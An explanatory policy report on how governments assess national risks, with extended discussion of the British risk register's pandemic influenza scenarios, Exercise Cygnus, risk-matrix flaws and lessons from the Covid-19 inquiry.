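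British assessors consider the intent of possible attackers, their ability to carry out an attack and the vulnerability of their targets. All three have to be present, so a group that badly wants to attack but lacks the means should get a low score. Britain then puts the result in the same percentage classes it uses for floods, although over two years rather than five. This makes attacks easier to compare with floods than they are in the Netherlands, but also makes the judgement about attacks look more exact than it is. Intent and ability can also influence each other. A determined group will look for people with the skills it lacks, and one that acquires a weapon may become more ambitious.

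### Extremism without an attack

Extremism can damage a country even without a terrorist attack. The scenarios in the Dutch guide's risk diagram include mass polarisation, manipulation of public administration and a confrontation between ethnic minorities and the extreme right. Analysts can use a process scenario for gradual developments like these. If the development is mainly deliberate, they use the verbal likelihood scale above.

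This works for a foreign campaign to bribe officials, where someone has a plan and a target, but it is awkward for polarisation, which can result from many people's separate decisions without anyone intending it. Polarisation also doesn't start on a particular day, so experts have to decide how bad it must become to count as the scenario occurring. That decision may affect their estimate of its likelihood more than any evidence does.

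Under the guide, damage to democracy counts only if it is structural and national in scale, so a single threat to a local councillor would not qualify. Experts consider damage to Parliament and local councils, public servants, the police, the courts, constitutional rights, and values such as tolerance. They also count damage whose effects will appear only later. The guide's examples include a parallel society that denies the government's authority and a substantial part of the population losing trust in politicians.

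Senior officials choose the themes of an assessment that counts distrust of politicians as harm to national security, though citizens may have good reasons for that distrust. The guide also lists anti-democratic views among the possible causes of damage, which could lead assessors to treat lawful opinions as a danger. Having outside experts do the scoring helps only if they are free to conclude that the government caused the problem.

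The standard formula also gives little weight to harm concentrated in one area. With equal weights, a scenario that did catastrophic damage to democracy and no other harm would score 8.1, about half of the 15.6 for the multiple attack in the earlier worked example. The collapse of a democracy would also do other kinds of harm, but a slow decline might not do so for years.

In 2016 the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts grouped disorder, subversion, extremism and terrorism under one theme, because gradual processes can suddenly lead to riots or attacks. Subversion by foreign actors ranked 19th of the 30 scenarios for impact and "subversive enclaves" ranked 22nd, well below the multiple terrorist attack scenario. The network said subversion had not yet occurred on a very serious scale, but saw signs that the risk was growing. By 2022 its list of nine leading threats included Russian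 hybrid operations, which can combine methods such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

### Norway, 22 July 2011

On 22 July 2011 a right-wing extremist killed 77 people in Norway, eight in a bombing at the government offices in Oslo and 69 at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. Earlier that year the Police Security Service had said in its public threat assessment that far-right extremists would not be a serious threat to Norwegian society in 2011. This does not necessarily mean that Norway needed a better estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

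The independent 22 July Commission, which reported in August 2012, put more emphasis on other failures. It concluded that the authorities could have prevented the attack on the government offices by carrying out security measures they had already adopted. Officials had planned years earlier to close the street beside the main building, but it was still open. The commission also found that the police could realistically have reached Utøya and stopped the attacker sooner. It thought that the Police Security Service might have noticed him beforehand if it had worked better and looked more widely, but found no basis for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attacks.

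If Norwegian assessors had put the chance of such an attack within five years at 10% instead of 1%, the police still would not have known who was planning it, where or when. Officials might have closed the street sooner, so a better estimate could have saved lives indirectly. But they already knew about that weakness and had agreed on what to do. Closing the street might also have led the attacker to choose another target, whereas a faster police response would have been useful wherever he went.

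So better response capabilities would probably have mattered more, provided they worked in practice. A witness described the attacker's vehicle to the police within minutes of the explosion, but the police took more than an hour to issue a national alert. The commission blamed leadership, coordination and attitudes more than a shortage of money or legal powers. An assessment that only counted police officers and vehicles would have missed much of this, while a realistic exercise might have revealed it.

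The Norwegian case suggests that preparations should not depend on a forecast of who will attack, because police do not need to know a gunman's ideology in advance to respond quickly to a mass shooting. One case cannot settle how a government should divide spending between intelligence and response. Intelligence services sometimes stop attacks, and governments do not usually appoint commissions to study the attacks that were prevented.

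### What current assessments do

Britain and the Netherlands still compare malicious risks with accidents and natural disasters. In the Dutch assessment of 2016, attacks by lone terrorists scored low for impact because the analysts expected them to cause temporary fear but no lasting disruption. In the 2022 assessment, such attacks stood out for their likelihood.

A likelihood score estimates the chance of an attack given the defences in place when experts make the judgement. It can help a government decide how much attention terrorism deserves compared with floods or pandemics. Before choosing which buildings to protect, officials also need to work out which targets attackers would switch to. This will matter especially for the National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in 2025, because he wants it to guide spending.

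## The British risk register and pandemic influenza, 2005 to 2019

British officials have compared attacks with floods, blackouts and epidemics since 2005, when they began producing a classified National Risk Assessment. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact of any risk in the first public register, in 2008. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* (2015) still listed it as the most significant civil emergency risk. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, confirms in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023) that an influenza pandemic was also a Tier 1 national security risk throughout his time in office. Influenza is a good test of the British method because officials had a long record to work from and ministers were paying attention.

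### How a risk reached the matrix

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit set up in 2001 after fuel protests and floods, ran the assessment. *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (2023) describes the process as it worked in 2016 and 2019, before Hargreaves became the secretariat's director in 2020. Departments first identified risks in their own policy areas that could cause an emergency as defined by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Each risk's owner then wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario with expert advice and scored it, and the secretariat plotted the scores on a five-by-five matrix.

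The Department of Health was responsible for the pandemic influenza risk, and a scientific advisory committee on modelling supplied the key numbers. Specialist groups challenged the evidence from the departments responsible for each risk, a senior official in each department approved its entries, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser checked the science before ministers agreed the whole document.

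In the 2017 register, each step up the five-point likelihood scale meant a roughly tenfold increase in probability, and officials left out risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. The middle column below shows the classes these two rules imply, and the right-hand column shows the narrower classes in the *National Risk Register* (2023).

| Likelihood score | 2017 edition, chance in five years | 2023 edition |
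|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% to 0.05% | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.5% to 5% | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 50% | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 50% | above 25% |

The 2016 assessment had five impact dimensions: deaths, casualties, economic damage, social disruption and psychological impact. The 2019 edition had seven:

- human welfare, which combined deaths, casualties and the need for evacuation and shelter
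- behaviour, including public outrage
- the economy
- essential services
- the environment
- security, including policing and the courts
- international relations

Owners scored each dimension from 0 to 5, and officials combined the scores into a single score. The methodology chapter of the 2017 register does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot test the British ranking as they can test the Dutch one. Owners also stated how confident they were in each assessment, partly to show where better evidence would help.

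### Planning for consequences

Alongside the matrix, officials produced planning assumptions about how large an emergency national and local responders should prepare for. They listed consequences that many risks share, such as deaths, disrupted transport and overloaded hospitals. For each consequence, they identified the risk that would produce the worst case, called the driver risk, and took the planning figure from that risk's scenario.

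Influenza was the driver risk for deaths in both 2016 and 2019, so a local planner did not need a separate estimate of deaths for every flood, fire and epidemic. Likelihood played little part in setting the figure, because it came from the worst scenario regardless of that scenario's probability. The Cabinet Office left likelihood out of the planning assumptions it published for businesses in 2015.

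This is capability-based planning in which one scenario sets each target, so an error in the scenario carries over to the target, as with the American targets of 2007. Planning assumptions also describe harm as if it had already happened. A council can use a figure for deaths to work out how much mortuary space it needs, but not whether anyone could have prevented those deaths.

Hargreaves defended the approach by pointing out that a coronavirus pandemic would share many consequences with influenza, including mass illness, disruption to schools and hospitals, and public outrage. This is a reasonable defence of the list of consequences, but it does not show that the country had the capabilities to stop a different virus from spreading.

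### Where 750,000 deaths came from

The influenza entry in the 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, assumes that up to half the population falls ill and up to 2.5% of those people die, or 750,000 deaths from about 30 million cases. Up to 1.2 million patients (4%) would need hospital care, and a quarter of those would need intensive care. The 2019 edition raised the death toll to 820,000, which is 2.5% of 32.8 million cases.

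Officials estimated likelihood by counting the four influenza pandemics of the past hundred years. Only the 1918 pandemic had a death rate among patients as high as the scenario's. One such event in a century suggests a chance of about 1 in 20 over five years, which was just enough for a likelihood score of 4. A steady 1% chance per year gives 4.9% over five years, which would have scored 3.

The likelihood and the impact also describe different events. The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK. Adjusted for population growth, that is at most about half of 750,000. The 750,000-death scenario combined a 1918-style death rate with a very high number of cases. The assessors called this combination "relatively (but unquantifiably) improbable" and warned that combining the figures could be misleading. The chance of 750,000 deaths was therefore probably lower than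 1 in 20.

The assessors considered two other versions of the pandemic:

| Version | Chance in five years | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Milder, like 1957 or 1968 | about 15% | tens of thousands |
| Reasonable worst case | about 5% | up to 750,000 |
| More severe | 0.5% at most | millions |

The severe scenario was based on avian influenza, which in some outbreaks had killed around half of the people known to have caught it. The assessors saw no reason why a strain adapted to humans could not kill more than 10%. If it infected as many people as the main scenario and killed 10% of patients, three million would die. Since the severe scenario had a 0.5% chance of happening, its expected deaths were 15,000, compared with 37,500 for the main scenario. The assessors described the severe scenario's impact as off the scale, and its probability was a hundred times the minimum for including a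 risk in the assessment. Even so, planners did not have to prepare for it.

Officials asked local planners to aim to cope with a national total of 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, rather than 750,000. Perhaps half would occur within three weeks, which would mean 35,000 to 52,500 extra deaths a week at the peak, in a country where roughly 11,500 people normally die each week. Anything worse would require national support.

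Influenza scored 5 for economic impact in both 2014 and 2016, although the estimated cost rose more than tenfold. The costs listed in the 2014 edition, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), add up to about £140 billion. The 2016 estimate was around £2,000 billion, mostly because officials now valued each death at nearly £2 million. The new calculation counted deaths twice, once in their own dimension and once as an economic loss.

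### The disease in the other box

New diseases other than influenza had a separate entry. In the main volume of the 2016 assessment, the Cabinet Office (2024) rates its confidence as high for the influenza entry and low for this one. The worst likely case in this entry was an outbreak among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, and the assessors thought sustained spread in Britain was unlikely. The 2017 register gave the toll as several thousand people ill and up to 100 dead.

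The assessors based this on SARS, MERS and Ebola. SARS infected just over 8,000 people before health authorities contained it in 2004. These were sensible precedents, but Britain had escaped the outbreaks, so they could not show what would happen if a new virus spread as easily as influenza. A longer historical record might have helped. *Module 1*, Hallett's (2024) report for the Covid-19 Inquiry, lists the "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK and may have been a coronavirus, but the influenza assessors' hundred-year count began too late to include it.

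The planning system relied on the influenza scenario to cover new diseases, although low confidence could have been a reason to write a second, worse scenario for them. The inquiry later criticised this choice.

### A strategy for coping

The government published its UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011. The strategy divided the response into five phases: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. It relied on a stockpile of antiviral drugs large enough to treat people with symptoms, good hygiene, and a vaccine that would take at least four to six months to arrive. The working presumption was that the government would not ban public gatherings.

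According to the 2014 assessment, officials did not expect to stop the virus, because influenza has such a short incubation period that cases would appear around the world before anyone could contain it. Measures to slow its spread within Britain would have "very limited or partial success" and could not be relied on to buy time for a vaccine. Officials had commissioned reviews of the evidence on face masks, school closures and mass gatherings, and updated them in 2014.

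This argument was specific to influenza. Health workers have more time to find and isolate an infected person's contacts if a disease takes longer to incubate or rarely spreads before people feel ill. The assumption also affected the scenario. Assessors left countermeasures out of the 750,000 figure because they could not predict how well these would work. This made the estimate of harm cautious, but planners could not use the scenario to compare countermeasures or to judge whether closing schools for a month was worthwhile.

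### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the government tested its influenza plans in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. Officials had begun planning it in 2014 but postponed it because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services. Most worked from their usual offices, communicating by phone and email, and ministers attended simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee.

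The exercise's scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, when vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Up to half the population would fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die. Public Health England's report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), describes this as close to the worst case used for planning, although the death toll was about a quarter to half of the 750,000 in that worst case.

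The report found that Britain's command arrangements were sound but that its preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew four main lessons:

- **No overall plan.** The response depended on many separate documents, and nobody had an overview of them. Some plans and organisations named in the 2011 strategy no longer existed.
- **Missing legal powers.** Departments needed temporary changes to laws and regulations to keep services running, and the report recommended preparing these in advance.
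- **Guesses about the public.** Participants considered mass burials and rationing hospital treatment without much evidence of how people would react.
- **Too little spare capacity.** Demand exceeded what local services could handle, especially in hospitals, social care and the management of the dead.

One plan to free hospital beds relied on moving patients into care homes and other social care. Local responders doubted that the care system, which like the health service was short of staff, could look after them.

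The exercise may have made the country look better prepared than it was, because only eight of the 42 local forums in England and Wales took part. The forums relied on a few specialists, such as experts in managing large numbers of deaths, and some health officials supported more than one forum. In a real pandemic, all 42 forums would need the same people at once. One participant said that the agency could not have provided the same level of support in a real emergency.

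Cygnus was better at finding such gaps than the risk matrix because it made people use their plans, but it could not show whether the plans had the right aim. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), the exercise was not designed to consider other pandemics or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. It started in week seven, so it skipped the period when such measures might have done the most good.

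The UK government accepted all 22 detailed recommendations, according to its *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*, and officials drafted a bill containing emergency powers for an influenza pandemic. But Katharine Hammond, a former director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the inquiry that the work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, The Independent reported.

### Ranking influenza viruses

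A national assessment treats pandemic influenza as one risk, but many influenza viruses circulate in animals, and laboratories have to choose which to make trial vaccines against. The American health agency CDC developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for this purpose. It uses multi-criteria analysis to assess how likely a virus is to start spreading easily between people and how much harm it would do if that happened.

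Experts score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria:

- **The virus:** its genetic variation, how well it binds to human cells, how easily it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it.
- **The population:** existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and how closely the virus matches available vaccine candidates.
- **Its spread so far:** where it occurs in animals, which species it infects, and how many people have caught it.

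The experts do not choose the weights directly. They rank the criteria by importance for each question, and a formula turns each rank, k, into a weight:

w(k) = (1/10) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/10)

The top criterion gets about 29% of the weight, the second 19%, the third 14% and the last 1%. Human infections rank first for the question about emergence, and disease severity ranks first for the question about impact. If new evidence raised a virus's score for human infections from 5 to 8, its emergence score would rise by almost 0.9 points. The same change on the lowest-ranked criterion would add 0.03 points.

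Experts may find it easier to agree on the order of the criteria than on percentage weights. But the formula always gives the first criterion 29 times the weight of the last, even if the experts think the two are nearly equal in importance.

In 2017 the CDC assessed a strain of H7N9, a bird influenza that had infected people in China, mostly through contact with poultry. It scored 6.5 for emergence and 7.5 for impact, which put it ahead of the other viruses the agency had assessed. The World Health Organization's Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA), introduced in 2016, uses nine criteria that are much the same as the CDC's.

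These scores help officials decide which virus to develop a vaccine for first, but they are not probabilities, so an emergence score of 6.5 does not mean a 65% chance of a pandemic. The tools also work only for influenza. Governments could use them to compare H7N9 with other bird flu viruses, but not to decide how much to spend on influenza and how much on coronaviruses.

### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

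Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The 2023 British scales can be used to illustrate this. If deaths are the only impact, an impact score of 4 covers 201 to 1,000 deaths.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 6% | 4% |
| Deaths | 210 | 900 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Impact score | 4 | 4 |
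| Expected deaths | 12.6 | 36 |

Risk A ranks higher on the matrix, although risk B has nearly three times the expected deaths. A government might reasonably give extra weight to large disasters, but that would also favour B. The matrix gets the order wrong because A is just above the boundary between two likelihood classes and B is just below it.

Cox also showed that such errors can be systematic. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is the two multiplied together. A simple matrix divides both scales in half and rates a risk "low" if it is in the lower half of both and "medium" if it is in the upper half of only one. Now suppose more severe events are less likely, so that likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with a severity of 0.375 has a likelihood of 0.375, so its risk is about 0.14, which the matrix rates low. An event with a severity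 of 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65, so its risk is only 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

Governments should take this case seriously because very severe disasters tend to be rarer than mild ones. Few national assessments will fit Cox's line closely, so his example shows that the ranking can fail completely, but not that Britain's did.

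A matrix can also hide large differences within a single box. The 2016 assessors noted that the milder influenza pandemic and the reasonable worst case were of the same order of magnitude in both likelihood and impact. But the milder pandemic's 15% chance of 30,000 deaths gives 4,500 expected deaths, about an eighth of the figure for the worst case. On the 2023 scale, anything above 1,000 deaths gets the top score, a lower threshold than the Dutch one. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which uses a similar method, starts its top class at 5,001 deaths.

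### What the register claimed

The political scientist David Blagden drew nine lessons from the British approach in *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018). He focused on its use in national security strategy, where likelihood and impact scores also have to cover hostile states. Unlike a natural influenza virus, hostile states and terrorists can respond to British policy.

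Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty argued in *National Risk Registers* (2012) that governments present political choices as objective, a habit they called "security scientism". Their criticism applies more directly to influenza, and the two versions of the influenza assessment give it some support. In the classified version, officials said that the figure of 750,000 deaths came from an improbable combination of assumptions. In the public register of 2017, they acknowledged that nobody could predict exactly what a pandemic would be like, but they gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths without the warning about assumptions, so readers could not see the judgement behind the upper figure.

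Defenders of the matrix reply that nobody should use it to calculate the best way to spend a budget. The government says the matrix is for comparing risks and informing contingency planning. Officials who need more detail can read the entry behind each point, which gives the estimated likelihood, the death toll and often a range. A minister can also take in one page of points more easily than several dozen entries, and may then ask why two risks are so far apart.

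For influenza, this reply is largely convincing. Any sensible method would have put it near the top, and the planning assumptions came from its scenario rather than its exact position on the matrix. But position did affect which risks got attention, because the government wrote national contingency plans for the highest-priority risks. In the 2017 register, officials judged new infectious diseases less likely than pandemic influenza to spread within the UK, and estimated that they would cause at most 100 deaths. Discussing the matrix would have corrected those judgments only if someone had questioned the scenario.

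## What Covid-19 showed about risk assessment, 2020 to 2026

Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (2023) that Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023. He had chaired a parliamentary committee on risk assessment, and recalled a senior official telling it that other governments considered the British assessment a "gold standard".

A national risk assessment can fail to protect a country in three ways. Officials may overlook a risk, describe it with the wrong scenario, or describe it well but lack the capabilities to respond. Each failure needs a different remedy. If British officials already knew about the risk of a pandemic, searching more widely for risks would not have helped, nor would better scenarios if nobody acted on them.

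Three reviews provide evidence on the UK's national risk assessment. The fullest account is the *Module 1 report* (2024) by Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and who could compel officials to hand over documents. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, covers all extreme risks and draws on a restricted version of the assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first outside review of the assessment's method in 2021, at the Cabinet Office's request, and published its lessons in 2023.

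### Officials had identified the risk

Hallett rejected the claim, which several government departments made to the Inquiry, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Coronaviruses had already caused the SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2003 and the MERS outbreak in South Korea in 2015. In 2017 the World Health Organization put both diseases on its list of diseases that most urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" to stand for an infection that nobody had yet discovered. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, had warned in 2003 that another SARS outbreak might be uncontrollable and said the country needed more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds.

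Ministers knew that pandemics were a serious danger. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, an official told him in a note that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. If anything, the note overstated the risk. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, including a mild one, while the 2016 assessors put the chance of the worst case at about 1% a year. Multiplying the note's two numbers gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, three times the roughly 7,500 expected from the worst case alone.

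The Lords committee found that the British process was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. This does not explain what went wrong with Covid-19, because pandemics were already at the top of the list. The finding may be true of other risks, and planners did set aside an even deadlier influenza pandemic because it seemed so unlikely.

### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The assessment of 2019 had two scenarios for human infectious disease.

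| | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who fall ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Assumption about control | Leaves out all countermeasures | Basic contact tracing stops the outbreak |

The influenza scenario was large enough, unlike the American one. Covid-19's toll by January 2023 was close to the bottom of the range of 210,000 to 315,000 deaths that local planners aimed to cope with. (The comparison is rough, because the planners expected those deaths within about 15 weeks, and the Covid-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns.)

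British planners built an assumption about control into each scenario. They expected influenza to spread whatever they did, and they expected outbreaks of any other new disease to stay small because contact tracing would stop them. Neither scenario described a disease like Covid-19, which could infect millions but which testing, tracing and isolation could slow.

The gap began with fairly careful advice. In February 2013 an expert committee told the health department that an outbreak on the scale of SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The department wrote a scenario only for a SARS-scale outbreak, so on the matrix the danger appeared to stop at 200 deaths. The experts' inability to estimate a larger outbreak was a reason to explore several versions of it, though leaving out such risks is a common temptation under deep uncertainty.

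Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. She thought it more realistic to build capabilities from a good assessment and adapt them quickly in a crisis. Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything and that it was reasonable to put influenza first, but she criticised officials for excluding everything else of that size. One extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would probably have shown that Britain had no large-scale tracing system.

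Hancock argued that Britain's "flawed doctrine" of planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He had been responsible for that doctrine for eighteen months, so he had an interest in saying he had inherited it, but other witnesses partly agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic. The two mistakes are hard to separate. A coronavirus scenario with no countermeasures would mostly have led to more planning for mass deaths. But officials had better reasons to think containment would fail against influenza than against any other disease, so choosing influenza helped to keep the doctrine in place.

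### What Britain had and what it lacked

Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment for an influenza pandemic. The drugs act on influenza viruses, so they were of little use against Covid-19. The equipment was useful, though Hancock said officials had trouble getting it out of storage quickly. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said the country as a whole never ran out of equipment, but some places did.

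For other new diseases, the health service had commissioned four treatment centres for airborne infections, each with two beds. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned for a few hundred cases at most. In February 2016 it took part in Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed its own outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

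The health department never assigned those actions to anyone. It completed some in part, but it did not produce the South Korean paper, and it suspended a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time. When Covid-19 arrived, South Korea had a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, while Britain had to build its testing and tracing systems. Britain also improvised its lockdown, and the Treasury had no plan for an economy in which most people stayed at home for months. The government has since put its total spending on Covid-19 at more than £376 billion.

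Britain probably lacked these capabilities because neither scenario called for them. But it also lacked some that the influenza scenario clearly did call for, and a better scenario would not have supplied those. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still unfinished, and providing extra capacity in social care had been a known problem for years. The board in charge of the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Oliver Dowden, one of the ministers responsible, said those preparations also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could move to other work.

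Even when ministers asked the right questions, it did not help. In February 2017 a committee chaired by Theresa May, then prime minister, agreed that planners should describe pandemics with various characteristics and consider more radical ways to stop transmission. The officials' work plan two months later included neither, and the committee never met again.

The assessments also listed a capability that may not have existed, which can make a risk look smaller. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government produced only interim plans belonging to health agencies, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national one had ever existed.

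### Scoring a risk together with the response

Hallett recommended that assessors identify the capabilities a risk calls for, and then reassess the size of the risk given the capabilities the country has. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance in the next five years of a new virus that would kill 400,000 people if nothing stopped it, which amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. If a testing and tracing system had a one-in-four chance of containing the virus, expected deaths would fall to 15,000. British assessors in 2016 valued each death at nearly £2 million, so the reduction would be worth about £10 billion, and a system that cost £1 billion a year would be well worth the money. Officials could not make this calculation with their influenza scenario, because it left out everything the government might do.

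The same omission hid the harm that the response could do. In 2022 an official board pointed out that the assessments had never considered the risks of restrictions such as lockdowns, although lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture how one risk can make another worse. An assessor who wants to include these effects has to guess what ministers would do, which is awkward for a civil servant. But leaving them out means assuming that ministers would do nothing, which is the least likely outcome in a severe pandemic.

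The reviews are less convincing about likelihood. The Academy recommended against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because assessors cannot estimate it confidently for every risk. It wanted the government to consider impact and how prepared the country was, and Hallett agreed. This would keep the government from neglecting unlikely disasters, but ranking risks by impact alone ignores useful information about probabilities, just as maximin does.

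In the example, the tracing system costs £5 billion over five years and is worth buying if the chance of the virus is above about 2.5%. Checking likelihood against a threshold at the end of the analysis, as in robust decision making, meets the Academy's objection better than giving likelihood less weight.

The Lords committee went further, saying the core of the British assessment was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". It wanted the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general resilience. Spare hospital beds and a healthier population would have helped in 2020, and would help in many other emergencies. But testing laboratories and contact tracers are useful mainly against infectious disease, and Britain would still have had to imagine a particular kind of epidemic to discover that it needed them.

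### Did capability scores predict anything?

A government that does not know how likely a disaster is might prefer to measure how well prepared it is. The most prominent attempt to do this for pandemics was the 2019 Global Health Security Index, produced by Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. It scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Airmic, a trade body for risk managers, has pointed out that the index ranked Britain among the best-prepared countries in the world, ahead of Japan and South Korea.

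Early studies compared countries' scores with their reported cases and deaths, and found either little correlation or that countries with higher scores had done worse. Later studies adjusted for age and under-reporting, with mixed results. These adjustments matter because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries tend to have older populations, better death records and higher scores.

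In an invented example, a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else it infects. Country A is well prepared and limits infection to 10% of its population, while Country B lets the virus reach 20%. Country B has fewer old people and records only a third of its Covid-19 deaths.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | High | Low |
| Population over 65 | 20% | 5% |
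| Population infected | 10% | 20% |
| Reported deaths per million | 1,080 | 230 |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,080 | 690 |
| Actual deaths per million, if B had A's age structure | 1,080 | 2,160 |

Judged by reported deaths, the well-prepared country seems to have done nearly five times as badly as the other. Once researchers correct for both problems, it has done twice as well. A correlation between preparedness and higher reported deaths is therefore weak evidence that preparedness is useless.

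To correct for under-reporting, researchers usually use excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect in a normal year. This count includes Covid-19 deaths that doctors missed, but it also includes people who died because hospitals were full. Countries with poor death records have no reliable count of Covid-19 deaths or excess deaths, so their estimates come largely from a statistical model. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If they compared the two countries at the same infection rate, Country A's advantage would disappear, because it came entirely from preventing infections.

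Even a carefully adjusted correlation cannot show that the capabilities saved lives. Countries that score well also tend to be richer, and a government's choices in the first weeks may have little to do with its laboratories. Comparing two countries in detail gives better evidence about how a capability works. South Korea's response suggests that rapid testing and isolation can contain a coronavirus, at least for a time. But South Korea differs from Britain in many other ways, and two countries are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

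A total score can also mislead ministers because, like any weighted sum, it lets strengths offset weaknesses. A country with excellent vaccine research and no contact tracers may have a good average, but its researchers cannot trace contacts while everyone waits for a vaccine. Hallett thought the right question about Britain's ranking was what the country had been prepared for. She concluded that it had been prepared to carry out its 2011 influenza strategy, which the government abandoned almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

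Officials' assessments of their own preparedness can be just as misleading. Before Covid-19, the Welsh government's risk register suggested that the government had become better able to reduce the impact of a pandemic. Its most senior official, Andrew Goodall, later told the Inquiry that the entries were too general and had probably given false assurance.

### New scenarios and a new exercise

The UK government said it agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report and accepted many of its recommendations. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a minister claimed that the government had accepted nearly all of them in whole or in part, and that outside experts had challenged the new 2022 risk assessment much more than earlier ones. That assessment had more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases.

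According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), scenarios now cover five routes of disease transmission: air, contact, food and water, blood or sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes and ticks. Organising scenarios this way is sensible because the route largely determines which countermeasures will work; masks, for example, do not protect against a virus carried by mosquitoes.

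The Health Security Risk Assessment, which the UK Health Security Agency first published in June 2026, uses the same five routes. It covers 22 risks over five years and treats a coronavirus pandemic separately from an influenza pandemic, which closes the gap that Covid-19 exposed. For some risks, it rates how much worse the effects would be for groups such as prisoners, people in social care and the poorest fifth of the population. The agency shows uncertainty with arrows on the matrix, which span two classes when assessors have low confidence in a score.

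The agency's scenarios may still have gaps like those before 2020. Only two have "pandemic" in their titles, and both are respiratory. For diseases that spread through blood or sex, the examples are drug-resistant gonorrhoea and hepatitis B, although HIV caused a pandemic by that route within living memory. The agency left out Disease X because it did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of the existing scenarios but says it cannot guarantee this. Before 2020, officials similarly assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. The assumption is much safer with two pandemic viruses and five routes of transmission than with a single virus, but nobody has tested it.

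The government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. Ministries, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part over three main days. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Hallett had recommended holding such an exercise at least every three years. She said it should cover everything from the first outbreak to later waves, because the scenario in Exercise Cygnus had begun with the virus already widespread.

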